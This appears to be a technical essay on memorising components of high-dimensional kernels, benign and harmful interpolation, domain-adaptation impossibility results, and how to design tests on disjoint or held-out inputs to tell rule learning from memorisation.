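In high dimension, a kernel can have a large memorising component although nobody put one there. Many kernels depend only on the inner product of the two inputs, K(x, x′) = f(x · x′/d), where d is the number of coordinates. El Karoui (2010), in *The spectrum of kernel random matrices*, studied the matrices of such kernels when n and d grow in proportion. If the coordinates are independent with mean zero and variance one, the kernel matrix approaches

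$$\left(f(0) + \frac{f''(0)}{2d}\right)\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top} + f'(0)\,\frac{XX^{\top}}{d} + \bigl(f(1) - f(0) - f'(0)\bigr)\,I.$$

The rows of X are the training inputs and 𝟏 is a column of ones. The first two terms belong to a kernel that can learn only a constant and a linear function. The last term is a multiple of the identity matrix, so it acts like a spike of height ρ = f(1) − f(0) − f′(0). Every eigenvalue of the true matrix converges to the corresponding eigenvalue of this approximation.

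The overlap of two inputs is t = x · x′/d, which is close to 1 when an input is paired with itself. For two different inputs, t is an average of d products that are as often positive as negative, so its typical size is 1/√d, or 0.018 for the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 photograph. The off-diagonal entries of the kernel matrix therefore depend on f only very near zero, where the straight line f(0) + f′(0)t approximates it very well. The spike is the difference between the true diagonal entry, f(1), and the value that line gives there, f(0) + f′(0).

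The terms that this approximation drops from each entry are small, but there are about n² entries, so together they could matter. The quadratic terms have size 1/d and all have the same sign. El Karoui showed that replacing them by their average makes no difference in the limit, and this replacement produces the small correction to the constant term. The cubic terms have size d^(−3/2), and a row of n of them has a negligible sum when n is proportional to d.

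For example, the exponential kernel, f(t) = eᵗ, has a constant part of 1, a linear part of t, and a spike of height e − 2, or about 0.718. The next table gives the same calculation for some other kernels, including those of wide two-layer networks on inputs of equal length. The erf activation is a smooth S-shaped function.

| Kernel | Linear part, f′(0) | Spike height, ρ | ρ divided by linear part |
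|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, f(t) = t | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| erf network, only output layer trained | 0.424 | 0.040 | 0.09 |
| erf network, both layers trained | 0.849 | 0.185 | 0.22 |
| ReLU network, only output layer trained | 0.250 | 0.091 | 0.36 |
| ReLU network, both layers trained | 0.500 | 0.341 | 0.68 |
| Exponential, f(t) = eᵗ | 1 | 0.718 | 0.72 |

Training both layers makes the spike relatively larger. A formula in Haas and colleagues implies that if the kernel for training the output layer alone is a sum of terms a_k tᵏ, training the hidden layer as well multiplies each a_k by k + 1. This doubles the linear term and at least triples every higher term.

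This kind of spike is wider than the one in the spiky-smooth kernel. The nonlinear remainder of the exponential kernel, eᵗ − 1 − t, has 78% of its full height at an overlap of 0.9, 21% at 0.5, and 0.02% at the typical overlap of 0.018. The component is delta-type only because independent high-dimensional inputs are almost never close together. If a test set contains near-copies of training inputs, the memorising component will carry stored labels over to them and make the test score too high.

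As the number of training points n grows, higher-degree terms move from the memorising part to the structured part. A term of degree k in f gives off-diagonal entries of size about d^(−k/2) with varying signs, and the largest eigenvalue of an n-by-n matrix of such entries is roughly √(n/dᵏ). Terms with dᵏ much larger than n therefore contribute little beyond their diagonal, while terms of lower degree remain in the structured part. In *Strong inductive biases provably prevent harmless interpolation*, Aerni, Milanta and colleagues (2023) prove a version of this for convolutional kernels when n grows like a power of d. They split the kernel into its leading eigenfunctions and a tail, and show that the eigenvalues of the tail's matrix all stay between two positive constants.

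Taken literally, the rule of thumb implies that with 50,000 training images and d = 3,072, where n is far below d², a kernel of this type could learn only linear rules and would have to memorise the rest. The limit is less severe for real photographs because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, which leaves far fewer independent directions. El Karoui's inputs lie close to a sphere and are almost perpendicular to each other, and he too notes that real data may or may not share this property. The smoothness of the kernel matters less. *The spectrum of random kernel matrices* (2012) extends the linear approximation to kernels for which f need only be differentiable at zero, for a large class of input distributions.

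### Labels worth memorising

Some labels follow no rule, so a model has to memorise them. The past tense of "jump" follows from a rule of English, but "went" has to be learned separately. In the Rules-and-Facts model of Farné and colleagues, learning such exceptions is part of the task.

Each input in the model consists of d independent Gaussian numbers. With probability 1 − ε, its label follows a rule, the sign of w · x, where w is a fixed hidden vector. With probability ε, the label is a coin toss, and the example represents a fact. The learner sees n examples without knowing which ones are facts. Farné and colleagues measure the fraction of facts in the training set that the learner gets wrong and the fraction of new inputs on which it breaks the rule. A fact looks exactly like label noise to the learner, but forgetting one counts as an error here, unlike in earlier work on noisy labels.

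When n and d grow in proportion, a kernel affects both errors only through its linear part a = f′(0) and its spike height ρ, which are listed in the table above. Without a ridge, every kernel with a positive ρ recalls all the facts, however many there are. A linear classifier has no spike, and under squared loss it can recall them all only when n is smaller than d.

Learning the rule is a separate matter. Under squared loss, the ridge κ that gives the lowest error on new inputs is

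$$\kappa = \max\left\{a\left(\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right) - \rho,\; 0\right\}.$$

The spike already acts as a ridge of size ρ, so the best explicit ridge makes up the difference between ρ and a target. The expression in round brackets is a noise-to-signal ratio. The best linear function of the inputs explains a fraction 2(1 − ε)²/π of the label variance, and the rest acts as noise. With 10% facts the ratio is 0.94. Without facts it is still 0.57, because a linear function cannot reproduce labels of exactly +1 and −1.

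The ratio of ρ to a determines how a kernel divides its capacity. If this ratio equals the target, the model recalls every fact and learns the rule as well as any kernel in the family can, without a ridge. If the ratio is smaller, a ridge can reduce the error on new inputs to the same minimum, but the model then fails to recall some facts. If the ratio is larger, the model recalls every fact but learns the rule less well than it could. A ridge cannot fix this because it only adds to ρ.

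With 10% facts, the target is 0.94. The erf and ReLU kernels for a trained output layer, at 0.09 and 0.36, are both below it and need a ridge. The exponential kernel, at 0.72, is also below it, but would be above the target of 0.57 if there were no facts. One can also tune a kernel to meet the target. For exp(−η(1 − t)), a Gaussian kernel on a sphere, η = 1.2 does this with 10% facts. A larger η makes the kernel narrower and its spike relatively larger. Simulations with d = 3,000 agreed closely with the theory, and two different kernels with the same a and ρ gave matching results.

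Even a well-chosen kernel learns the rule slowly. When ε is fixed and n/d is large, the error on new inputs under squared loss falls as (n/d)^(−1/2), whatever the kernel or ridge. The best possible method is given the process that generates the labels but not which labels are facts, and its error falls as (n/d)^(−1). Quadrupling the data therefore halves the kernel's error but cuts the best possible error to a quarter. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can both reach the faster rate and recall the facts.

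### Fixed kernels and trained networks on photographs

Farné and colleagues then adapted the task to CIFAR-10. They labelled photographs of cats +1 and dogs −1. Photographs of cars, about a fifth of the training set, received random labels and served as the facts. The test set was 2,000 new photographs of cats and dogs.

For Gaussian kernels and about 12,300 training images, the trade-off was much as in the theory. With almost no ridge, the best kernel had a value between two typical images of about 0.1% of its peak. With a tuned ridge, the best kernel was wider, and that value was about 2%. This makes sense if a narrow kernel's spike has the same effect as the ridge added to a wide one. Unlike in the theory, two kernels with the same a and ρ performed differently. On real images the structured part is more than a linear function, so these two numbers cannot describe it completely.

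Networks that learn their own features did better. Farné and colleagues trained a two-layer and a four-layer convolutional network, each with about 2.7 million weights, on 6,144 images, of which 1,228 were cars. They used squared loss and no weight decay. After training, they froze every layer except the output layer, which they replaced with a linear one fitted by ridge regression at every penalty strength from zero to infinity. Ridge regression has an exact solution at each strength, so imperfect optimisation of the output layer cannot explain the results.

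| Features below the output layer | Facts recalled without a ridge | Facts recalled at the ridge with the lowest test error |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, random | All | Many forgotten |
| Two layers, trained | Most or all | More than with random features, but some forgotten |
| Four layers, trained | All | All |

The trained four-layer network also had a substantially lower test error than the random features. Its memorising component seems to be in the learned features. The network passes only 432 numbers to its output layer, and a linear output layer could fit the random labels from those numbers only after the network was trained. The ridge that worked best for cats and dogs did not remove the stored labels. In a fixed-kernel model, a ridge strong enough to affect the rule usually reduces recall somewhat. In a deep network, regularising only the last layer may leave the memorised labels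 intact.

Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about networks in general. First, the architectures differ in more than depth, and Farné and colleagues do not claim that depth alone explains the difference. Second, the facts all concerned cars, while the rule concerned only cats and dogs. A network that recognises cars can store their labels in features that hardly affect how it classifies animals. In the Gaussian model, facts and rule-following examples come from the same distribution, which makes them harder to separate. Randomly labelling some of the cats and dogs would have been a stricter test.

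### The case for harmless interpolation

In its strongest form, the benign-overfitting view is that the spike that memorises noise does little damage and also protects the structured part of the fit from that noise. A high-dimensional kernel has such a spike without anyone adding it. The spike absorbs noise at the training inputs, which new inputs from the same distribution almost never come near, and it also acts as a ridge, so no one has to tune a penalty. According to Haas and colleagues, the survey *Deep learning* explains benign overfitting in high dimension by this split into a regularised smooth part and a spiky part.

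Fitting noise can even be necessary. Aerni and colleagues prove that, for some kernels, the ridge with the lowest error on new inputs leaves a training error strictly below the noise level. A ridge strong enough to prevent the model from fitting any noise would therefore make it learn the rule less well. Where some labels are facts, the model also needs to memorise them. Haas and colleagues add that benign overfitting is more common in classification than in regression, which fits the earlier observation that only the sign of the output may matter.

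These arguments are sound for the average error on fresh draws from the training distribution, but they give no guarantee for inputs outside the training support. Most also concern the limit of growing data, where the structured part eventually learns its full share of the rule. With a fixed amount of data, rules that few examples support can remain mostly unlearned. A benign interpolant also need not be the best model in its family. In the Rules-and-Facts model, for example, adding a ridge to any kernel below the target ratio would lower its error on new inputs.

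### Strong inductive biases make interpolation harmful

An inductive bias is a model's preference for functions with a certain structure. Aerni and colleagues show that interpolation can stop being harmless when this preference is strong, even if it is the right one for the task. Their theory uses convolutional kernels, which compare two inputs patch by patch:

$$K(x, x') = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} f\!\left(\frac{x_{(k)} \cdot x'_{(k)}}{q}\right),$$

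where x_(k) is the patch of q neighbouring coordinates that starts at position k. A small filter size q is a strong bias towards functions that combine only nearby coordinates. The inputs are random lists of +1s and −1s, and the true rule is a product of a few neighbouring coordinates, such as x₁x₂, with Gaussian noise added to the labels.

For a product of L coordinates, the interpolating model fails to learn a fraction of the rule of order dq^(L−1)/n. This agrees with the share formula, since the eigenvalue of the rule on the training set is about n/(dq^(L−1)) and the spike has constant height. For the rule x₁x₂ and n = d² examples, the unlearned fraction is about q/d. A filter that covers 1% of the input leaves roughly 1% of the rule unlearned, while one that covers most of the input leaves a large part of the rule unlearned. If the labels had no noise, the smallest filter that fits the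 rule would be best.

The error from noise tends to grow as the filter size q shrinks, although not at every step. The overlap of two patches is typically about 1/√q, which is much larger than 1/√d when the filter is small. The nonlinear part of the kernel is then further from a pure spike, so noise stored at one training input affects predictions at other inputs. The structured part also fits some of the noise, because the spike then acts as a ridge that is weak compared with the structured part's large eigenvalues.

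Aerni and colleagues illustrate the balance for the rule x₁x₂, with n proportional to d² and a noise variance proportional to d^(−0.6). They set the filter size to q = d^β, so a larger β means a weaker bias. The error from the unlearned part of the rule then scales as n^(β−1), and for β between 1/2 and 2/3 the error from noise scales as n^(0.2−β). The two rates are equal at β = 0.6. Above 0.6, the interpolating model does as well as the best ridge model, up to a constant factor. Below 0.6, the error from noise dominates, and the best ridge model's error falls strictly faster as n grows. The ridge model's training error then approaches the noise level, so it fits almost none of the noise.

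Two experiments with neural networks show the same pattern. In the first, Aerni and colleagues trained small convolutional networks to distinguish images of scattered circles from images of scattered crosses. The shapes were at most 5 pixels wide, and 20% of the 200 training labels were wrong. They compared networks that fitted every label with networks whose training was stopped when test error was lowest.

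| Setting | Effect of fitting every noisy label | Wrong labels fitted at the best stopping point |
|---|---|---|
| Circles and crosses, filters 5 pixels wide | Clearly higher test error | None |
| Circles and crosses, large filters | No loss | All |
| Satellite images, 12 rotated copies of each | Clearly higher test error | Almost none |
| Satellite images, no extra copies | Little or no loss | More than half |

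The satellite images were 7,680 EuroSAT pictures in ten classes of land use, again with 20% wrong labels. Here the bias came from adding rotated copies of each picture to the training data, each with the original's label, which pushes a network towards predictions that do not depend on orientation. Adding one copy of each picture, turned by 180 degrees, was enough to make interpolation harmful.

Aerni and colleagues made the convolutional layer much wider to check whether the small-filter networks simply had too few parameters, since overfitting often does the most harm when a model is barely large enough to fit its data. At a filter size of 5, the gap between stopping early and fitting every label remained large. The harm also depended on wrong labels. When all labels in the circles-and-crosses task were correct, fitting them all was harmless at every filter size, and the smallest filter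 gave the lowest test error.

The four-layer network differed from these in recalling every random car label at its best test error, even though convolutional networks also have a fairly strong bias. The position of the unpredictable labels probably explains much of the difference. Aerni and colleagues put wrong labels on the same kinds of image that they tested on, so a network that fitted those labels had to distort the rule it needed for the test. The cars were a separate kind of image. Whether a network can memorise without harm seems to depend on how easily it can tell the inputs with unpredictable labels from the rest, and on how much spare capacity it has.

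## What a test on disjoint inputs can and cannot show

An i.i.d. test detects a memorising component only if the newly drawn test inputs are different enough from the training inputs. A test on disjoint inputs avoids this problem, but whether a model passes depends on assumptions that we cannot check with any amount of training data.

### When a lookup table passes an i.i.d. test

If the inputs have a continuous distribution, a new draw has probability zero of exactly matching a training input. A pure spike then adds nothing to any test prediction, so a model made only of spikes fails the test.

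With a finite set of inputs, the result depends on the size of the sample. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely prompts, and a coin toss has given each of them one of two labels, which it keeps from then on. No rule connects the prompts to their labels. After n training draws, the probability that a fresh draw is a prompt missing from the sample is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{1000}\right)^{n} \approx e^{-n/1000}.$$

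A lookup table gives the stored label for every prompt in the sample and guesses on the others.

| Training draws | Probability that a fresh draw is unseen | Expected i.i.d. accuracy of the lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.905 | 54.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 81.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.050 | 97.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 99.998% |

After training on 10,000 draws, a test of 10,000 more would contain an unseen prompt less than half the time. The near-perfect score correctly estimates accuracy on this distribution, and if the model will only ever receive these 1,000 prompts, nothing is wrong with it. But the score is not evidence that the model has learned a rule. If 100 of the prompts are excluded from training, the lookup table's accuracy on them is 50%.

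Real inputs are rarely equally likely. Suppose that half of all draws come from the 1,000 common prompts and the other half from prompts so rare that none ever repeats. After 10,000 training draws, the lookup table scores about 75%, which could easily be mistaken for partial learning. Scoring the two groups separately gives almost 100% on the repeated prompts and about 50% on the new ones.

### When a narrow kernel passes too

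A kernel that is slightly wider than a spike can pass an i.i.d. test on continuous inputs. Take the Gaussian kernel with bandwidth σ = 0.01 and the rule y = sin(2πx). The training inputs are 0, 0.01, 0.02, ..., 0.99, so neighbouring inputs are one bandwidth apart and the kernel value between them is 0.61. The minimum-norm interpolant follows the sine wave between the training inputs with negligible error, except near the ends of the interval. A fresh draw from [0, 1] almost always falls where the fit is good.

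If the test inputs come from [2, 3], each is more than 100 bandwidths from every training input, so no kernel value exceeds e^(−5000), or about 10^(−2171). The coefficients α_i are far too small to make up for this. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, the model would return exactly zero for every test input, whatever the training labels were. Its mean squared error is 0.5, the same as for an untrained model.

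With only five training inputs, at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the same kernel would also fail the i.i.d. test. The kernel falls to about 1% of its peak at a distance of 0.03, so the five labels would noticeably affect predictions on only about 30% of the interval. With 100 inputs, each label affects predictions at neighbouring training inputs, but none noticeably affects predictions on [2, 3]. An i.i.d. test can only detect regions within the training support that the labels don't affect.

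### Why training data cannot settle the answer elsewhere

Suppose two binary classifiers agree on the whole training support and give opposite labels everywhere else. They have the same loss on every possible training sample and the same score on every i.i.d. test, so more data from the training distribution cannot help us choose between them. On a disjoint test, their accuracies add up to 100%.

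The same argument applies to kernels. Let s(x) be 1 on the training support and −1 everywhere else, and define

$$K'(x, x') = s(x)\,s(x')\,K(x, x').$$

K′ is also a valid kernel. It equals K between any two training inputs, so both kernels give the same coefficients α_i, the same norm and the same course of training. But for an input x outside the support, K′(x, x_i) = −K(x, x_i) for every i, which reverses the sign of the prediction. So even if we knew exactly how a model relates the inputs in its training support, we could not tell from that alone what it predicts elsewhere.

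The model's built-in assumption about how outside inputs relate to training inputs determines its predictions on outside inputs. For the sine wave, adding up copies of the narrow Gaussian at every whole-number shift would make the kernel periodic, so the model would predict the same value at 2.25 as at 0.25.

| Kernel, fitted to the sine wave on [0, 1] | Prediction at 0.25 | Prediction at 2.25 |
|---|---|---|
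| Narrow Gaussian | 1 | 0 |
| Periodic version | 1 | 1 |
| Periodic version with its sign reversed outside [0, 1] | 1 | −1 |

If the sine wave continues, the periodic kernel is right on all of [2, 3]. It succeeds because it assumes the correct period, which the labels on [0, 1] could not establish. If the wave stopped at 1, the narrow Gaussian would be right instead. We can learn which assumption held on the test inputs from a disjoint test, but not from training performance.

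### Impossibility results for domain adaptation

One might hope to do better by giving the learner some information about the test inputs. In domain adaptation, a learner receives labelled examples from a source distribution Q and unlabelled inputs from a target distribution P, and is then tested on P. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked which assumptions about the two distributions would guarantee success. They considered binary labels and three common assumptions:

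- Covariate shift: the probability of each label given the input is the same under P and Q, although the inputs have different distributions.
- Similar inputs: the distance d = 2 sup |Q(A) − P(A)| is small, where A ranges over the sets of inputs on which two classifiers from a given class H disagree.
- A good joint classifier: some classifier in H has low error on both distributions. The quantity λ_H is the smallest possible sum of the two errors.

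| Assumptions | Do they guarantee success? |
|---|---|
| Covariate shift and a good joint classifier | No |
| Covariate shift and similar inputs | No |
| Similar inputs and a good joint classifier | Yes |

The first negative result requires a set of inputs on which the regions that members of H label 1 are nested inside one another, with at least three different regions. Threshold classifiers on a line, which assign the label 1 to everything below a cut-off, satisfy this. The second result requires the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that H can label in every possible way, to be much smaller than the number of possible inputs. If there are infinitely many inputs, any finite VC dimension is small enough.

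The conclusion is the same in both cases. For every ε > 0, there are a labelled source distribution and a distribution of target inputs on which every learner can fail, however large its samples. For each learner, the target inputs can be labelled so that covariate shift holds and the other assumed quantity is at most ε, yet with probability at least 1/2 the learner's target error is at least 1/2. This applies to any learning algorithm, including those that can choose an answer outside H.

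The proofs use disjoint supports. In the simplest construction, the source inputs are the odd multiples of a small number ξ, all with label 0, and the target inputs are the even multiples. Because the points interleave, any threshold classifier gives label 1 to nearly the same fraction of source and target inputs, so d is small. The target labels could be all 0 or all 1. Both possibilities satisfy covariate shift, because no input occurs in both distributions, and both give the learner the same data. The learner's errors under the two possibilities add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more.

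The covariate shift assumption rules out almost nothing here, since it only constrains labels on inputs that the two distributions share. Ben-David and colleagues point out that the problem can also arise when the supports overlap. Giving the missing points a very small probability leaves the examples essentially unchanged. If the set of possible inputs is much larger than both samples, the same input is unlikely to appear in both, and any pattern of labels is then consistent with the assumption.

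Reweighting the training data to resemble the test data does not solve this. Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly over [0, 1], with label 1 except between 0.7 and 0.9, where the label is 0. The best threshold classifier has its cut-off at 0.7 and is wrong on the last tenth of the interval. If the target inputs all lie in that tenth with label 1, ordinary training gets every one of them wrong, while reweighting gets nearly all of them right. If the target labels there are 0, the results are reversed. Ben-David and colleagues make both versions consistent with covariate shift by alternating source and target points in the last tenth. Standard importance weights divide the target probability of an input by its source probability, so when the supports are disjoint, the weights are zero at every training input and cannot be used.

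The positive result shows why the capacity to memorise matters. For any classifier in H, the errors on the two distributions differ by at most λ_H + d. With threshold classifiers and interleaved points, d is small even though the supports are disjoint. If H also contains lookup tables, two of its members can disagree on exactly the target inputs, so d takes its maximum value of 2 and the bound guarantees nothing. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) presents a version of the bound that uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. This distance is 1 for disjoint supports, whatever H contains, so this version cannot rule out an error of 100%.

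Even under stronger assumptions, learning may still require a great deal of data. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, showed that even if a small class contains a perfect classifier for the target task and the two distributions are closely related, the total sample needed can grow without bound as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, most of that sample can be unlabelled target inputs, which are often much easier to obtain than labelled ones.

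The impossibility results are worst-case, so they don't predict that a given model will fail on a given task. A learner whose assumptions fit the true rule can succeed on interleaved points, on [2, 3] or anywhere else. But the results do mean that any guarantee of success outside the training support requires an assumption about the labels there.

### Predicting the error when the rule continues

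If one assumes how the rule continues, the size of the error becomes a calculation. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived a formula for the average test error of kernel regression when the training and test distributions differ. It builds on the eigenfunctions φ_k of the kernel, which play the role that label patterns played earlier but are defined over the whole training distribution instead of one sample. If η_k is the eigenvalue of φ_k, the corresponding eigenvalue of the kernel matrix on n training inputs is about nη_k. The average fitted function contains a share

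$$s_k = \frac{n\eta_k}{n\eta_k + \tau}$$

of each pattern. This has the form of the earlier share formula, with an effective ridge τ in place of ρ. The effective ridge is the explicit ridge plus a contribution from every pattern. Patterns too weak to learn add about η_k each, so a memorising component with a spike of height ρ adds about ρ in total.

Let a_k be the weight of pattern k in the true rule, so that b_k = (1 − s_k)a_k is the part left unlearned. The test distribution enters through the overlap matrix, whose entry O_jk is the average of φ_j(x)φ_k(x) over test inputs. With label noise of variance v, one can rearrange the formula of Canatar and colleagues as

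$$E_{\text{test}} = \sum_{j,k} b_j\,O_{jk}\,b_k + \frac{\gamma'}{1-\gamma}\Bigl(v + \sum_k b_k^2\Bigr),$$

with γ = (1/n)Σ s_k² and γ′ = (1/n)Σ s_k² O_kk. The first term is the error from patterns that the average fit has not fully learned. The second comes from label noise and from the accident of which inputs were in the sample.

When the two distributions are the same, O is the identity matrix, so every pattern has average square 1 and different patterns are uncorrelated. A shift can change both properties. If O_kk is 4, an unlearned part of pattern k adds four times as much to the error as it would on the training distribution. The off-diagonal entries can raise or lower the error. Suppose two patterns each have an unlearned part of 0.3 and both diagonal entries stay at 1. The first term is 0.18 if the patterns are uncorrelated on the test inputs, 0.27 if their correlation is 0.5, and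 0.09 if their correlation is −0.5.

To check that a distribution shift can help, Canatar and colleagues took 1,000 MNIST images of eights and nines and kept the training distribution uniform. They then adjusted the test probability of each image, using gradient descent to minimize the predicted error and gradient ascent to maximize it. The predicted error was lower with the first set of probabilities than when the test distribution was also uniform, and higher with the second. The measured errors of kernel regression and of networks 2,000 units wide were close to these predictions. Both tests reused the training images, so they show the effect of changing the distribution, not of testing on disjoint inputs.

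A linear kernel cannot learn the weights of coordinates that never vary in training. If the rule depends on 60 coordinates and only 40 of them vary in training, the other 20 leave a fixed error on test inputs that vary in all 60, regardless of the number of training examples. Even so, Canatar and colleagues found that with fewer than 60 examples, training on the 40 most important coordinates could give a lower test error than training on all 60, because the model learned the important weights sooner.

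Some rules extend outside the training range without extra training examples. In their supplement, Canatar and colleagues show that for a linear rule and a linear kernel, uniform inputs on a narrow interval give the same learning curve as Gaussian inputs of equal variance, apart from the scale of the test inputs. They also tested a nonlinear rule, using a kernel made of cosine waves and training inputs from a limited interval. The fit was accurate inside the interval once there were as many examples as waves, but an accurate fit outside it took more than a hundred times as many examples.

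The underdetermination argument still applies to the formula. The weights a_k are averages over the training distribution, so two rules that agree on the training support have the same weights. The formula therefore applies only if the rule remains the same combination of patterns outside the support. It is derived with the replica method, a statistical physics technique that is not fully rigorous. Canatar and colleagues limit the formula's use for neural networks to the fixed-kernel regime.

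### When memorised noise leaks into test predictions

A component that memorises harmlessly on the training distribution can add noise to predictions elsewhere. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, analysed this for linear models with more input coordinates than training examples. Their training inputs vary strongly in k major directions and weakly in many minor ones. The minor-direction terms in the inner product of two different inputs nearly cancel, so the part of the linear kernel from those directions is delta-type on the training distribution, and the model stores label noise there.

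Now let the test inputs have α times the variance in the major directions and β times the variance in the minor ones. Up to constant factors, the excess error caused by label noise, as a multiple of the noise variance, is

$$V \approx \alpha\,\frac{k}{n} + \beta\,\frac{n}{R}.$$

Here R is the effective number of minor directions, which is largest when their variances are equal. The table applies the formula to n = 100 and k = 10, leaving out the constants.

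| Test inputs | R = 200 | R = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution (α = 1, β = 1) | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| More variance in major directions, less in minor (α = 2, β = 0.1) | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Less variance in major directions, more in minor (α = 0.1, β = 2) | 1.01 | 0.03 |

With 200 minor directions, most of the error comes from stored noise, so extra variance in those directions raises the error most. With 10,000, the stored noise is spread so thinly that most of the error comes from the major directions, and the same two shifts have the opposite effect. Adding minor directions makes the model more robust to changes in β but not to changes in α. If α and β both increase, the error rises with either number of minor directions.

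The theorem assumes that the training data allow benign overfitting and that the training and test covariance matrices share directions. Mallinar and colleagues relaxed these assumptions in experiments on CIFAR-10 with two classes. Blurring the test images reduced their variance and lowered the linear interpolant's error, while adding noise raised the error. When they applied both, a model trained on 500 images had a lower error than on the ordinary test images, but the noise raised the error of one trained on 2,000.

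Neural networks followed the theory only when the inputs had more coordinates than there were training examples. With 200 examples and 2,000 coordinates, three-layer ReLU networks matched the predicted order of errors. With 20 coordinates, even the shift that was predicted to help gave a higher error than the original distribution, and widening the network did not change this. ResNets, a standard type of deep convolutional network, behaved the same way on CIFAR-10 photographs. Most networks in use have far more parameters than training examples but don't have more input coordinates than examples, so the linear theory is probably a poor guide to them.

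Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024) extend the linear analysis to test inputs with any covariance matrix in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*. They find that overfitting remains benign if the shift in the major directions is bounded and the total test variance in the minor directions is at most a constant multiple of the training variance there. How that variance is spread over the minor directions does not matter. If the total is much larger than in training, the excess error of ridge regression can fall as slowly as 1/√n. Principal component regression, which discards the minor directions before fitting, achieves a rate of 1/n as long as the rule depends mainly on the major directions.

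Results for general kernels often rely on the ratio of test to training probability instead. *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025) describes one such result, in which ordinary kernel ridge regression with a suitable ridge achieves the best possible worst-case rate without reweighting if the rule has a finite norm under the kernel and the ratio, or its mean square, is bounded. Neither is bounded when the supports are disjoint, because the test inputs have zero probability in training. The linear results can still apply, because variances along shared directions can be compared even when the distributions share no inputs, but they depend on the assumption that one linear rule holds everywhere.

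### What a failed or passed test implies

If a model passes an i.i.d. test and fails on disjoint inputs, the rule it learned did not transfer to those inputs. The failure alone does not identify the shortcut channel, or even show that there was one. The next table is for a task with two equally common labels.

| What the model does on the disjoint inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guesses, because it only stored training labels | 50% |
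| Uses a spurious feature that is now unrelated to the label | 50% |
| Uses a spurious feature whose relation to the label is now reversed | 0% |
| Applies the intended rule to half of the inputs and its opposite to the rest | 50% |
| Extends a rule that was correct on the training support in the wrong way | Anything from 0% to 100% |

An accuracy well below 50% rules out pure guessing, since the model must be applying some rule that is wrong on these inputs. Very different models can have an accuracy near 50%. The result in the last row can occur without a memorising component or a spurious feature. For example, suppose the true rule is y = x up to 1.5 and y = 3 − x above it. A linear kernel trained on [0, 1] learns y = x without storing anything, and at x = 3 it predicts 3 instead of 0.

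The relation between inputs and labels may also have changed between training and testing, so a model could have learned the training rule perfectly and still fail. *Is sophistication a panacea?*, a 2026 analysis of random-feature models for financial forecasting, cites earlier work suggesting that such changes can be more common than covariate shift in tabular data, because of missing variables and hidden confounders. A model can also fail when the test requires a different kind of answer. LaBonte, Lai and Muthukumar (2025) proved in *Task Shift* that minimum-norm linear models fitted to class labels generally cannot predict the underlying numerical values, even on inputs from the same distribution.

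Passing a test on disjoint inputs is strong evidence against pure memorisation. A model that guesses between two equally likely labels has less than one chance in a million of getting all 20 independent test inputs right. But passing does not rule out a memorising component. In the earlier two-point example with ρ = 100, the model predicted 0.14 instead of 3, yet it would pass a test that checked only whether the output was positive. Measuring the numerical error would show how little the model had learned.

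Passing a test on disjoint inputs also does not show that the model uses the core feature, because new inputs can carry the same spurious feature with the same relation to the label. For example, scans of new patients from the original hospitals would be disjoint from the training scans, but a model could still use the metal tokens to tell which hospital each scan came from.

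## Designing a test with unseen symbols and combinations

A disjoint test is most useful if the intended rule, stored labels and the most likely spurious features would each produce a different score on it. To build one, the tester decides what to withhold from training, then checks that the model can succeed only by using the intended rule. The procedure below uses the example of two-letter strings, labeled +1 if the letters are the same, as in AA, and −1 if they differ, as in AB.

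### The procedure

The first step is to write down the rule, including how it labels the test inputs. Suppose the training set labels AA and BB +1, and AB and BA −1. These labels fit the rule "+1 if the letters are the same, −1 otherwise", but they also fit "+1 for AA and BB, −1 for everything else". The two rules give CC different labels. The chosen rule should also give every test input exactly one label. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2024) ensure this in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* by requiring that no string match two of the patterns that determine the labels.

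The next step is to choose the factor to hold out. If the rule treats symbols as interchangeable, as "same letters" does, one can withhold whole symbols. This doesn't work for addition, because no model can infer the value of a digit that never occurred in training, so a failure would be uninformative. For addition, one has to hold out combinations instead. For example, 3 and 4 can both occur in training, but never together.

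Holding out combinations can create a spurious feature. If the test consists of all the blue squares in a set of coloured circles and squares, every blue picture left in the training set is a circle, so blue predicts the shape. Before training, it is worth calculating how well each part alone, such as colour, predicts the label on the remaining training data, and how the same predictor would score on the test.

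The third step is to check that no test input, or close copy of one, occurs in training. Exact matching misses copies that differ only in spacing or capitals. A more direct check gives each test input the label of its nearest training input and scores the result. If that lookup beats chance, a model may also be able to beat chance by using stored labels. The result depends on how nearness is measured. The variable names total_1 and total_2 are different strings, but a language model splits text into smaller units, and these names may share most of theirs. With a pretrained model, researchers also have to state which stage of training the symbols are new to. Very strict filtering can leave only odd inputs, and the test then partly measures how hard those are.

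The test should also include a chance baseline and a random-label control. The control is the same model trained on the same inputs with random labels, as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. An input that occurs more than once must keep the same random label. If the model cannot fit the random labels, it is less likely that it fit the true labels by memorising them. If it can, memorisation remains possible but unproven. If the control reliably scores above chance on the test, the setup probably has a fault.

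The chance baseline depends on the test labels. If 70% of them are +1, a model that always answers +1 scores 70%. Scores from guessing also vary more on small tests. On 100 balanced examples, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a score of 58% is weak evidence that a model does better than chance.

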